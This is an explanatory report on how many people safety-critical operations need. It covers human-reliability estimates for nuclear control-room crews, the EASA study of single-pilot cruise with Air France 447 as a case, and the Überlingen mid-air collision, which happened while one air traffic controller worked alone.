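A team runs a nuclear control room, but one person is accountable for the shift. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) describes the shift supervisor at its nuclear facilities as the senior manager on shift, responsible for the facility's overall safety and for coordinating its work.

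Fewer operators can be watching the panel than the rota lists. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) analyze a small coolant leak at a plant with three licensed operators available. One has to leave to check and set valves on three lower levels. Another may have to climb two levels to close some dampers, because their switches aren't in the control room, which would leave only one operator there.

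Bell and Swain also estimate the chance of mistakes in the work below. The senior operator has a 2 percent chance of forgetting to order it. The operator sent to do it, under stress and in protective clothing, has a 4 percent chance of forgetting each of the three stops. The combined chance that something is left out is about 13 percent, before allowing for colleagues who might catch the mistake. They concede that some of the adjustments behind these figures may be too pessimistic.

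### Putting a number on a crew

Those figures come from a method by two researchers at Sandia, an American government laboratory. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out to estimate how often people in nuclear plants make mistakes, so that engineers could include human errors in their calculations as well as equipment failures such as broken pumps. The final version, published in 1983, added a model of diagnosis that covers the control-room crew as a whole, with time counted from a compelling sign that something is wrong.

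| Time since the first clear sign | Estimated chance that the crew has not yet diagnosed the event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

On these figures, designing a plant to stay safe without operator action for 30 minutes instead of 10 cuts the chance of a failed diagnosis by a factor of 100, far more than adding an operator could be expected to. The estimates are very uncertain, though. The handbook's range for the 30-minute figure is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

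The model's figures already cover the whole crew, so an analyst who multiplied them again for a second or third person would count those people twice. For other tasks, analysts using the handbook start with one person and then estimate how much each additional person helps. An extra person helps more when the dependence between their failures is weaker.

Swain and Guttmann use five levels of dependence. Suppose each of two people would fail with probability *p* when working alone. The equations give the probability that the second person fails if the first has failed, and the last two columns show the results for *p* = 0.1.

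| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has | With *p* = 0.1 | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *p* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In these equations, when the first person errs, the second also errs one time in 20 with low dependence, one time in seven with moderate dependence, and half the time with high dependence. In the remaining cases, the second person fails at the usual rate.

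Making people better at their jobs therefore can't remove the problem. If two people each fail one time in a thousand, both would fail one time in a million if they were independent, but about 51 times in a million with low dependence. However good the two are, adding the second person cuts the failure rate by at most a factor of 20 with low dependence and a factor of 2 with high dependence.

Social loafing is one source of dependence, so results from the Berlin experiment can be roughly compared with the equation for high dependence. People working alone left 22 percent of diagnoses without a full check. Putting that figure into the equation gives 13 percent for a pair, which is what the real pairs left. The experiment had so few pairs that the close match could be luck, but it suggests that "high" is a realistic setting for two people doing the same check side by side.

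### When each person starts to count

Colleagues can't help until they arrive, so the final handbook gives a timetable of arrivals during an abnormal event, with an assumed level of dependence for each. The last column below is an illustration for a decision on which each person alone would fail one time in ten. It uses moderate dependence where the handbook allows low to moderate.

| Time after the crew recognises the event | Who joins the count | Dependence on those already there | Everyone fails |
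| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Operator at the controls | none | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | A senior operator | High | 0.055 |
| 5 minutes | Shift supervisor | Low to moderate | 0.013 |
| 15 minutes | Shift technical advisor | Low to moderate for diagnosis and major decisions, high to complete for detailed operations | 0.003 |

The senior operator, who is in the room from the start, cuts the risk by less than half. The shift supervisor and the advisor arrive later, but each cuts it by more than three quarters because they are less likely to share the operator's view of what is happening. For detailed operations, such as which switch to turn, the handbook assumes almost no reduction from the advisor, since an engineer will tend to defer to the person who works the panel every day.

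Three Mile Island does not fit this timetable well. The shift supervisor was there within minutes and accepted the same explanation as everyone else. An analyst who knew how misleading the panel was would have assigned high or even complete dependence to him as well, but few would have known this in advance.

### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities in the handbook are mostly expert judgements. Bell and Swain say that most of its error rates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, that its ranges are subjective, and that analysts should use better data when they can find them. They say there are no "cut-and-dried rules" for choosing a level of dependence. Two reasonable analysts could easily disagree about whether dependence is moderate or high, and in the example with *p* = 0.1, choosing high instead of moderate multiplies the estimated probability of a joint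 failure by 2.4.

The diagnosis table is also based on the assumption that a crew gets steadily closer to the correct diagnosis as it has more time. That may be true of a crew that is still puzzled, but a crew that has settled on a wrong explanation may stop looking for another, and then extra time helps little. This happened for most of the first two hours at Three Mile Island.

Later simulator tests found something similar. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with a leak inside a steam generator in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. In the straightforward version, 13 of the 14 crews found the leaking generator and closed it off within the 20 minutes allowed. In a harder version, a broken steam pipe hid the usual radiation warnings, and half of the crews took longer than 25 minutes. According to the handbook's table, the chance of a failed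 diagnosis at that point would be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the crews also had to close off the generator, but the gap is too wide for that extra step to explain fully. How clearly the instruments showed the problem mattered more than a few minutes' difference in the time available.

*A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (PHOENIX Method)*, a dissertation, argues that no other method had adequately traced dependence between human failures to its causes. The handbook's equations don't include causes, so an analyst rates dependence "high" because two people sit together, whether the real problem is shared training, a bad display or a junior who won't contradict a senior.

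The NRC has developed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce differences between analysts. It uses diagrams of the crew's expected response and treats uncertainty about timing explicitly. The version for assessing particular events lists staffing, teamwork and time pressure as separate influences. The NRC has also worked on a database to better support the estimates. Simulators could supply data for it. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) used them to study how long crews take to diagnose unexpected events and what kinds of mistakes they make, although crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong.

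### How small a crew can be

The American staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets minimum crew sizes in a table rather than requiring a probability. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. While the reactor is running, only a senior operator and another licensed person at the controls have to be in the control room. The other two may be elsewhere on site, so the rule guarantees two people in the first minute and four somewhat later.

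The table covers up to three reactors but has no entry for three run from one control room. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single room. The NRC first approved a crew of three senior operators and three operators. In 2021, the NRC accepted the company's case for a crew of three, without a separate shift technical advisor.

To justify a crew that small, the company first has to list what people must do in normal operation and in emergencies, how long each task takes, and which tasks could overlap. Real crews of the proposed size then have to work through difficult scenarios in a simulator, with trouble at several reactors at once. Evaluators check whether the crews finish the necessary tasks in time, how heavy their workload is, and how well they understand the state of the plant.

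Staffing needs are hardest to analyse on paper for emergencies. In *Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor*, Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes assessed minimum staffing at a Canadian research reactor. They point out that in abnormal conditions, tasks and their priorities change and some equipment may be unavailable.

Simulator tests have a different weakness, because nobody can run very many of them. A crew that passes ten scenarios out of ten might still fail up to about a quarter of the time, going by the usual 95 percent confidence limit. The tests are good evidence that three people can do the work, but much weaker evidence of how often all three would miss the same thing, which is the failure that a fourth person might prevent.

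An NRC report from November 2000 describes a simulator study in which crews of the size that 50.54(m) requires and smaller crews faced the same five accident scenarios. The study simulated a conventional plant and an advanced one with passive safety systems, which work by gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. Researchers need to compare both crew sizes and plant types to tell whether a small crew did well because three people are enough or because the plant was easier to run.

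The best argument for NuScale's small crew is the plant's design. The reactors sit in a pool of water and cool themselves without pumps, and the safety analysis doesn't rely on any operator action for the first 72 hours. In that time the company can bring in a whole new crew and rested engineers. But the three people on shift would have working controls from the first minute and could make an accident worse by mistake. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were running properly until the crew cut them back.

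Developers of microreactors, which are small enough to travel by truck, want to go further and run them with very few staff on site or monitor them from a distant control centre. New licensing rules for advanced reactors, 10 CFR Part 53, would make this possible. The version the NRC proposed in October 2024 has no table of minimum staffing numbers. Each applicant would instead propose a staffing plan and support it with analysis and tests. The plan would have to explain how operators could get engineering expertise when they need it, but the expert would no longer have to be a shift technical advisor.

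The proposal also has a separate class for reactors that would stay safe in an accident without any human action. Their operators would work under a general licence, and the company would train and examine them itself, whereas the NRC examines and licenses each operator at today's plants.

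## Airliners with two pilots or one

An airliner's crew may have to respond correctly within a minute, while some reactors are designed to give their crews half an hour, or even three days, before anyone has to act. Airlines therefore put two pilots in the cockpit and train them to work together. Some aircraft manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise, leaving the other alone with the automation for two hours or more.

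### Flying and monitoring

At any moment, one of the two is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who usually works the radio, reads out the checklists, and watches both the instruments and the pilot flying. The captain and the first officer can each do either job and commonly swap between flights.

Pilots do much of their monitoring aloud. A callout is a fixed phrase a pilot says when something changes or goes out of limits, such as the speed dropping too low. With many checklists, one pilot reads each item and the other looks at the switch or gauge before answering. In one form of cross-check, both pilots confirm they have the right lever before an action that is hard to undo, such as shutting down an engine.

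Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, describe a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot who wants to change the autopilot's mode first says so. The monitoring pilot checks that the change fits what they are trying to do before the first pilot makes it. Both then watch whether the aircraft does what they expected. This takes a few seconds and gives them a chance to catch a wrong mode before the aircraft behaves unexpectedly. Because the monitoring pilot has to answer, each can also tell whether the other is paying attention, which the silent student pairs in Berlin could not do.

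### Challenging the captain

Early airline captains worked and made decisions alone, and as crews grew, their members kept concentrating on individual tasks rather than working as a team. By the 1970s, engines and instruments were so reliable that most accidents involved crew mistakes. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, and nobody noticed in time that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His colleagues had mentioned the fuel but failed to get him to act.

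Airlines and government responded in the 1980s with crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Pilots disliked the early courses, which borrowed personality assessments from business schools. Airlines later switched to teaching behaviour that an instructor can see and grade during a simulated flight. Current courses teach that everyone makes mistakes and that the crew should catch them, so pilots find it less embarrassing to admit an error or point one out.

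A first officer who thinks the captain is wrong has a duty to speak up. A question is often enough, such as "Is the next turn to the right?" If the captain doesn't respond, the first officer should try other ways of saying it until the captain has clearly understood. Shively and colleagues note that the training makes crews more equal but keeps one person in charge, and the captain still makes the final decision.

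Nobody can say exactly how many accidents this has prevented, because aircraft and navigation improved over the same decades.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The flight was long enough to need three pilots. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. BEA's final report (2012) reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders.

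Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control switched off. The flight-control computers also turned off a protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The crew needed only to hold a known nose angle and thrust setting until the airspeed readings were correct again. The initial false readings lasted about a minute at most.

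| Minutes after disconnection | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes the controls. While correcting a roll, he also pulls the nose up. |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:22 | The monitoring pilot tells him to watch his speed and then to go back down. He agrees, but the aircraft goes on climbing. |
| 0:45 | The monitoring pilot starts calling the captain. A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds. |
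| 1:32 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, though the aircraft is still stalled. |
| 3:35 | The pilot flying mentions that he has been pulling the nose up for some time. The captain tells him not to climb. |
| 4:23 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

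BEA gave a major role to startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as an alarm in a quiet cockpit at night. Startle passes quickly but can disrupt a pilot's handling of the controls and first attempt to understand what is wrong. Surprise can last much longer, and these two pilots remained surprised until the end of the flight.

The automation kept giving the pilot flying new reasons to pull back on the stick, which could now stall the aircraft because the usual protection was gone. The flight director, which shows pilots on their screens where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and at moments it indicated a climb. BEA thought that the pilot flying might have followed it, which would have been a commission error. The stall warning misled the crew most, because the computers discarded its data whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots,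 so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

### Two people without a shared picture

The second pilot noticed the climb and within half a minute had correctly told his colleague to descend, so the accident does not show that a second pilot is useless. But he could not easily see what his colleague was doing, because on this Airbus each pilot has a small sidestick next to the outer wall, and moving one does not move the other. The captain learned only 48 seconds before the end of the flight that the pilot flying had been pulling back.

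The pair also had no clear leader. The captain had left without dividing the work between them or giving clear instructions. BEA concluded that he had implicitly put the pilot flying in charge, although that pilot had about 2,900 flying hours and the colleague monitoring him had 6,500. The monitoring pilot gave advice, briefly took control, lost it, and put much of his effort into calling the captain. Neither pilot said that the aircraft had stalled or reacted aloud to the warning. According to BEA, their failure to understand the situation and the collapse of their teamwork each made the other worse.

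The captain returned to the cockpit two minutes and 46 seconds before the crash. He had not heard the alarms begin or seen the climb, and the stall warning, which would have helped him most to understand the problem, stopped as he arrived. The BEA thought that by then only a crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have saved the aircraft.

The three pilots' failures were highly dependent, since neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand at high altitude, and all three were reading the same confusing displays. BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings in cruise on similar Airbuses, and the crew kept control in all of them, so two pilots were usually enough to handle this fault. A lone pilot who reacted as the pilot flying did would have had nobody to tell him to descend, but one who clearly understood the problem would have been better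 placed than the confused pair.

### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

European rules require two pilots on every commercial passenger jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Longer flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turns while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which a long-haul flight could leave with only two pilots. During the cruise, one would sleep, possibly outside the cockpit, while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations, in which one person would fly from take-off to landing, are a more distant idea.

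Pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. When fatigue is a risk, European guidance allows one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. This practice is known as controlled rest. At the airline Hilditch et al. (2020) studied, pilots took such naps on 63 percent of flights shorter than ten hours. The main differences under the new proposal are that the absence would be longer, up to 150 minutes in the version researchers tested, and that flights would be planned around it.

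The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot awake would be as safe as flying with two. Dutch and German aerospace centres did most of the work. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator trials. They then considered how the second pilot's absence would change each item on a list of possible problems, from a fuel leak to an unruly passenger. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety.

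### An engine fire after a nap

One set of trials tested how a pilot performs just after waking. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put crews in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, after a 3 a.m. start. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat, wearing electrodes that recorded his sleep. Later there was a simulated engine fire. In three crews, the captain had woken the first officer a few minutes before the fire because air traffic control had reported that the destination was closed. In two others, the first officer's rest had ended on schedule about an hour before it.

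| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest ended on schedule (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew pushes the fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

There was practically no difference on the urgent steps. The larger gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and the researchers did not regard clearing the warning as urgent.

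This is the study's most favorable result for the manufacturers, but it is weak. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but could recruit only five, who flew one version each, so they ran no statistical tests. They had also arranged for the first officer to be awake and in his seat before the fire broke out, so the trial did not test a pilot who is alone when an engine fire starts.

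One of the three first officers who were woken judged himself unfit to act. His captain did both jobs and checked his own actions as best he could. The crew still put out the fire, but a measure of speed alone would not show that the captain was temporarily working alone.

Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and some believed they had briefly nodded off. The early start and a ban on coffee and snacks probably made the fatigue worse. Crews said they found it difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. The researchers had given them no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so better procedures might solve part of that problem.

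### A first officer alone with a hard decision

The other trials put the junior pilot in charge. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes nine crews who each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, spent in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, while the first officer (in one crew, a second captain) stayed behind. After returning, the captain was supposed to take no part in actions or decisions for 15 minutes, the time the procedure allowed for grogginess to wear off.

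In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while the weather closed Lisbon airport, the obvious place to land. Four of the lone pilots called the captain back early. The other five waited until the doctor on board demanded an immediate landing. One of those five overlooked the closure and turned towards Lisbon. He discovered the mistake when he and the captain reviewed the decision, and they chose Faro instead.

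Rutten and colleagues use this case in their final report to show how vulnerable a lone decision is, but the full trial results are more mixed. In another crew, the returning captain first picked Lisbon without noticing the closure. Across both scenarios, Rutten and colleagues count eight flights in which the lone pilot chose a diversion before the captain was properly back on duty, and four in which the crew later changed it. Some of their other counts are lower, apparently because the captain was sometimes already in his seat.

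Crews that change a decision may not improve it. In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. Two crews switched from a nearer airport to London, about an hour further away, because they calculated that they needed its longer runway. Some crews had left reverse thrust out of that calculation, and the researchers could not tell whether they had done so deliberately.

During the hydraulic failures, the lone pilots carried out all the emergency checklists themselves. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Individual ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, so the median is a poor guide to what another pilot would experience.

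No crew flew these scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the trials can't show that lone pilots made worse decisions than a normal crew would have. They show only that some lone pilots made mistakes that a colleague helped to catch.

According to the timings in the trial report, the captain broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 flights by working the cockpit computers or joining in decisions before the time was up. These captains had not slept, so they could easily feel fit. A pilot who has just woken may also feel fit, and Rutten and colleagues warn that people judge their own grogginess badly.

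Obeying the rule could also delay a diversion. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland while he waited for his captain to become available, although the aircraft was showing a red instruction to land as soon as possible and the airports behind him were getting further away. Another said that a diversion was not a first officer's decision to make, but that 15 minutes was a long time to wait and he would have liked permission to start one. Captains said they wanted a part in any such decision because they bear full responsibility for the flight. An airline could give the pilot who is awake explicit authority to divert, so that he or she does not hesitate to act while the captain is asleep.

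### When the pilot who is awake falls ill

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated. This happened 51 times in scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. In charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were in aircraft with one pilot. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because a lone pilot who faints and recovers may never appear in an accident database. The aircraft with one pilot also had nobody to take over, whereas the current proposal keeps a second pilot on board.

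When one pilot becomes incapacitated, the other first has to notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and the slowest took four minutes. One suggested substitute for the second pilot is to have cabin crew check the cockpit every 15 minutes. If the illness were equally likely to begin at any moment, they would discover it after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the pilots took in the simulation. They might also fail to recognise that a pilot who was awake was confused. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

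Cameras that track the eyelids can detect drowsiness, though they may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. A button that the pilot must press at intervals would reveal a collapse but could miss confusion. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that detects as many kinds of trouble as a second pilot does.

Milder incapacitation may be fairly common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in every 200 solo stretches of two and a half hours. But the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness.

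The sleeping pilot then has to wake up, reach the controls and think clearly. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, although it varies between people and probably fades fastest at the start. In the Munich hydraulic scenario, the captains were back in their seats about two to six and a half minutes after the first failure, though the researchers had chosen how far they had to walk. Air France 447 hit the sea after four minutes and 23 seconds. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask. In emergencies this fast, a pilot asleep in the bunk can give little help.

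Recall also depends on the pilot at the controls wanting help. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Although the rules required two pilots, the captain's absence of a few minutes gave the co-pilot the opportunity. A planned absence of two and a half hours on every long flight would create many more such opportunities.

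Toilet breaks are another obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them, but a pilot flying alone while the other sleeps has to stay belted in for longer than that. If the flying pilot can't wait until the other is fully awake, the aircraft briefly has no fully fit pilot at the controls.

### From "not demonstrated" to "keep two pilots"

The study's conclusion supports the two-pilot rule only on the assumption that anyone who wants to change a very safe arrangement must first show that the new one is as safe. The second pilot checks decisions, notices when the other pilot is unwell and shares the work in an emergency. The researchers found no proven replacement for the checking or the noticing, so flying with one pilot has not been shown to be as safe, and on that assumption the rule stays.

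"Not demonstrated" could mean that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous, or that nobody has good enough evidence yet, and tests of 14 crews in two simulators can't show which. A larger trial would have the same limit as the tests of small reactor crews, because fatal accidents are too rare to show up in it. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the premise about the burden of proof. That premise is reasonable when one aircraft can carry several hundred people, but it is a judgement about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

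The manufacturers can object that the study assessed the wrong aircraft. They propose new systems that would monitor the pilot's condition, keep the aircraft stable if the pilot collapses, and help with emergency procedures. Rutten and colleagues assumed that a suitable aircraft would also automatically descend after losing cabin pressure and avoid other traffic. But the manufacturers did not give them details of several key systems, including those meant to detect incapacitation and to help a returning pilot catch up, and the researchers say repeatedly that they cannot estimate how well such systems would work. The study therefore can't refute the manufacturers' case or confirm that the undisclosed systems would work.

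Some of the new equipment might well address the causes of past accidents. Several crews in Munich named unreliable airspeed, the failure that began Air France 447, as a critical problem for a lone pilot, but said it is very unlikely on the A350, which has more backup in how it calculates speed. Such equipment would help less with failures that engineers have not foreseen, and a lone pilot would have nobody to compare explanations with. More automation can also surprise the pilot, for example when the aircraft suddenly swerves to avoid another one.

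A better objection is that today's cockpits don't always contain two alert pilots. In the project's survey, many pilots said they had fallen asleep on duty or had seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep might leave both pilots fresher for the landing, when mistakes are most dangerous, but the study could not establish whether it would. In Braunschweig, one of the two first officers who had a full rest was less tired afterwards than his captain, and the other was just as tired. The proposal also compares less favourably on the longest routes, where two pilots now stay awake while a third rests in the bunk.

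Simons et al. (2025), in a paper on the medical issues, add that data from such larger crews can't predict how boredom or sleep will affect a pilot who flies alone. Ries Simons was also a subcontractor on EASA's project, so the paper isn't entirely independent of it.

The evidence is good enough to reject the proposal for present-day cockpits. It doesn't establish that an airliner will always need two pilots awake.

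### Where the rules stand

EASA reached much the same conclusion, but only for the current cockpit design. Gilbert writes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that this was no surprise, because the agency had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would have to change first. As of October 2026, European airliners still need two pilots, and the American rule for scheduled airlines sets the same minimum.

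EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit", which would reduce the pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and to prove it with both pilots on duty. Only then would the agency consider new ways of staffing the cockpit. This is a cautious way to learn how often a monitoring system raises false alarms or misses a drowsy pilot, because a second pilot is there when it fails. But the second pilot will also catch the first one's mistakes and help with unexpected events, so the tests will provide much less evidence about how a pilot copes alone. Controlled rest could supply some of that evidence, since one pilot already flies alone while the other sleeps within arm's reach.

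The financial benefit to manufacturers is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let two pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Flying a whole trip with one pilot is even further off. Near the ground, nobody would have time to wake another pilot, so an automatic system would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly and take over. Regulators already allow some small business jets to fly with one pilot if equipment such as the autopilot is working. They accept the risk partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

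## The Überlingen collision and the controller working alone

Air traffic controllers often take turns to rest. The control centre in Zurich rostered two controllers for each night shift, and when traffic thinned out, one would rest in a lounge, usually until early morning. On 1 July 2002, during one of these breaks, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided above Überlingen, a German town near Lake Constance where Zurich controlled the airspace. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them children.

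The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed the night's events from flight recorders, radar data, radio recordings and four interviews with the controller. The times in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) are in UTC, two hours behind Zurich time.

### One controller at two workstations

The supervisor left at about 21:00 and the second controller at about 21:15. Technicians had just begun six hours of work on the centre's computers. From 21:13 the remaining controller's radar ran in a fallback mode, without the visual alert for aircraft on course to come too close. From 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. He had at first refused to give them up, but agreed when a departing system manager assured him that they would be back in about 15 minutes and that he had a backup telephone, which turned out to be faulty.

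He did not know that the visual alert was unavailable. Neither controller had read the written notices about the work, but the notices did not explicitly mention the loss of the alert.

Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, a small airport on the lake. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. He moved between the two workstations and tried several times to telephone Friedrichshafen.

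The controller had meanwhile cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet. At 21:30:11 the Tupolev's crew first called him and reported the same altitude. The two aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on crossing paths, and he did not notice the conflict.

### How two aircraft get opposite instructions

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works without help from the ground. It chooses a manoeuvre automatically, but the pilots have to fly it.

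Each aircraft's TCAS computer sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate where the other aircraft are and how fast they are closing, and every second it updates the time left until they are closest. At cruising height, it alerts the crew to the traffic about 48 seconds before that moment. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. A synthetic voice says, for example, "climb, climb", and a green arc on the vertical speed indicator marks the rate the pilot should reach.

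The two computers coordinate by radio before they issue these advisories, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. If both hold that rate for 30 seconds, the aircraft end up about 1,500 feet apart. Near Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet below the Tupolev, so its crew got "descend" to keep the two paths from crossing.

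The TCAS computers on the two aircraft coordinate their advice but not the pilots' actions. A pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS advises therefore moves vertically in the same direction as the other aircraft, which is worse than doing nothing. By a rough calculation, if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent would have put several hundred feet between them.

### The last two minutes

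| Time (UTC) | Time left | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21:33:24 | 2:08 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, Germany. Controllers there start trying to telephone Zurich. |
| 21:33:49 | 1:43 | The last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would preserve the required separation. |
| 21:34:42 | 0:50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic. The Boeing's copilot has just left his seat to go to the lavatory. |
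| 21:34:49 | 0:43 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | 0:36 | As he finishes speaking, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft start to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | 0:29 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
| 21:35:19 | 0:13 | The Boeing's pilots report a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear them. |
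| 21:35:32 | 0:00 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. One, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb command. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion, and when TCAS issued a command to climb faster eight seconds before the collision, only the copilot reacted aloud. The instructor was qualified to teach crew resource management, which is meant to prevent crews from disregarding a colleague's warning in this way.

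In the Boeing, the captain was briefly alone at the controls. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds of the advisory and descended as TCAS directed. He had practised this in a simulator, which none of the Tupolev's crew had done, and nobody had given him a contrary order. The comparison shows how little the extra people in the Tupolev helped when they had two conflicting instructions, but because of these differences it doesn't show that one pilot is better than five.

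The controller could not see what TCAS had advised, because the equipment sent no message to the ground, so he depended on the pilots to tell him by radio. The Boeing crew reported late, first because the captain was busy flying and then because the controller's exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency. When they did report, both Boeing pilots began speaking at once, and the Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same time. The radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not show up clearly until 21:35:24. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start down, decided that the problem was solved, and turned back to the Airbus.

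The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that TCAS would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed it.

### What a second controller could have changed

A second controller would have been most useful between 21:30:11, when both aircraft were at the same height, and 21:33:49. One person could have guided the Airbus while the other watched the upper airspace, with more than three and a half minutes to give an instruction that takes a few seconds. The centre's manual required a controller to give an approach to Friedrichshafen unrestricted attention, so under its own rules the work needed two people.

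For about another minute, a second controller could still have told the Tupolev's crew to descend before TCAS issued its advisories. The two aircraft would have passed closer than the rules allow, but any TCAS advisory would probably have matched the descent already under way.

After 21:34:56 a colleague could have done very little. Someone listening to the right frequency might have heard the Boeing's report, made 13 seconds before the collision. But the controller's first instruction to the Tupolev had taken nearly eight seconds to say, and the crew would then have needed time to react. The BFU doubted that the controller could have found a safe instruction by then, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending.

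The colleague resting in the lounge could help less readily than one at the next desk. He was out of earshot, so the controller would have had to telephone him, wait for him to arrive and explain the situation. The controller would also have had to overcome his reluctance to disturb his colleague's rest. When they agreed on the break, neither knew that the Airbus was coming.

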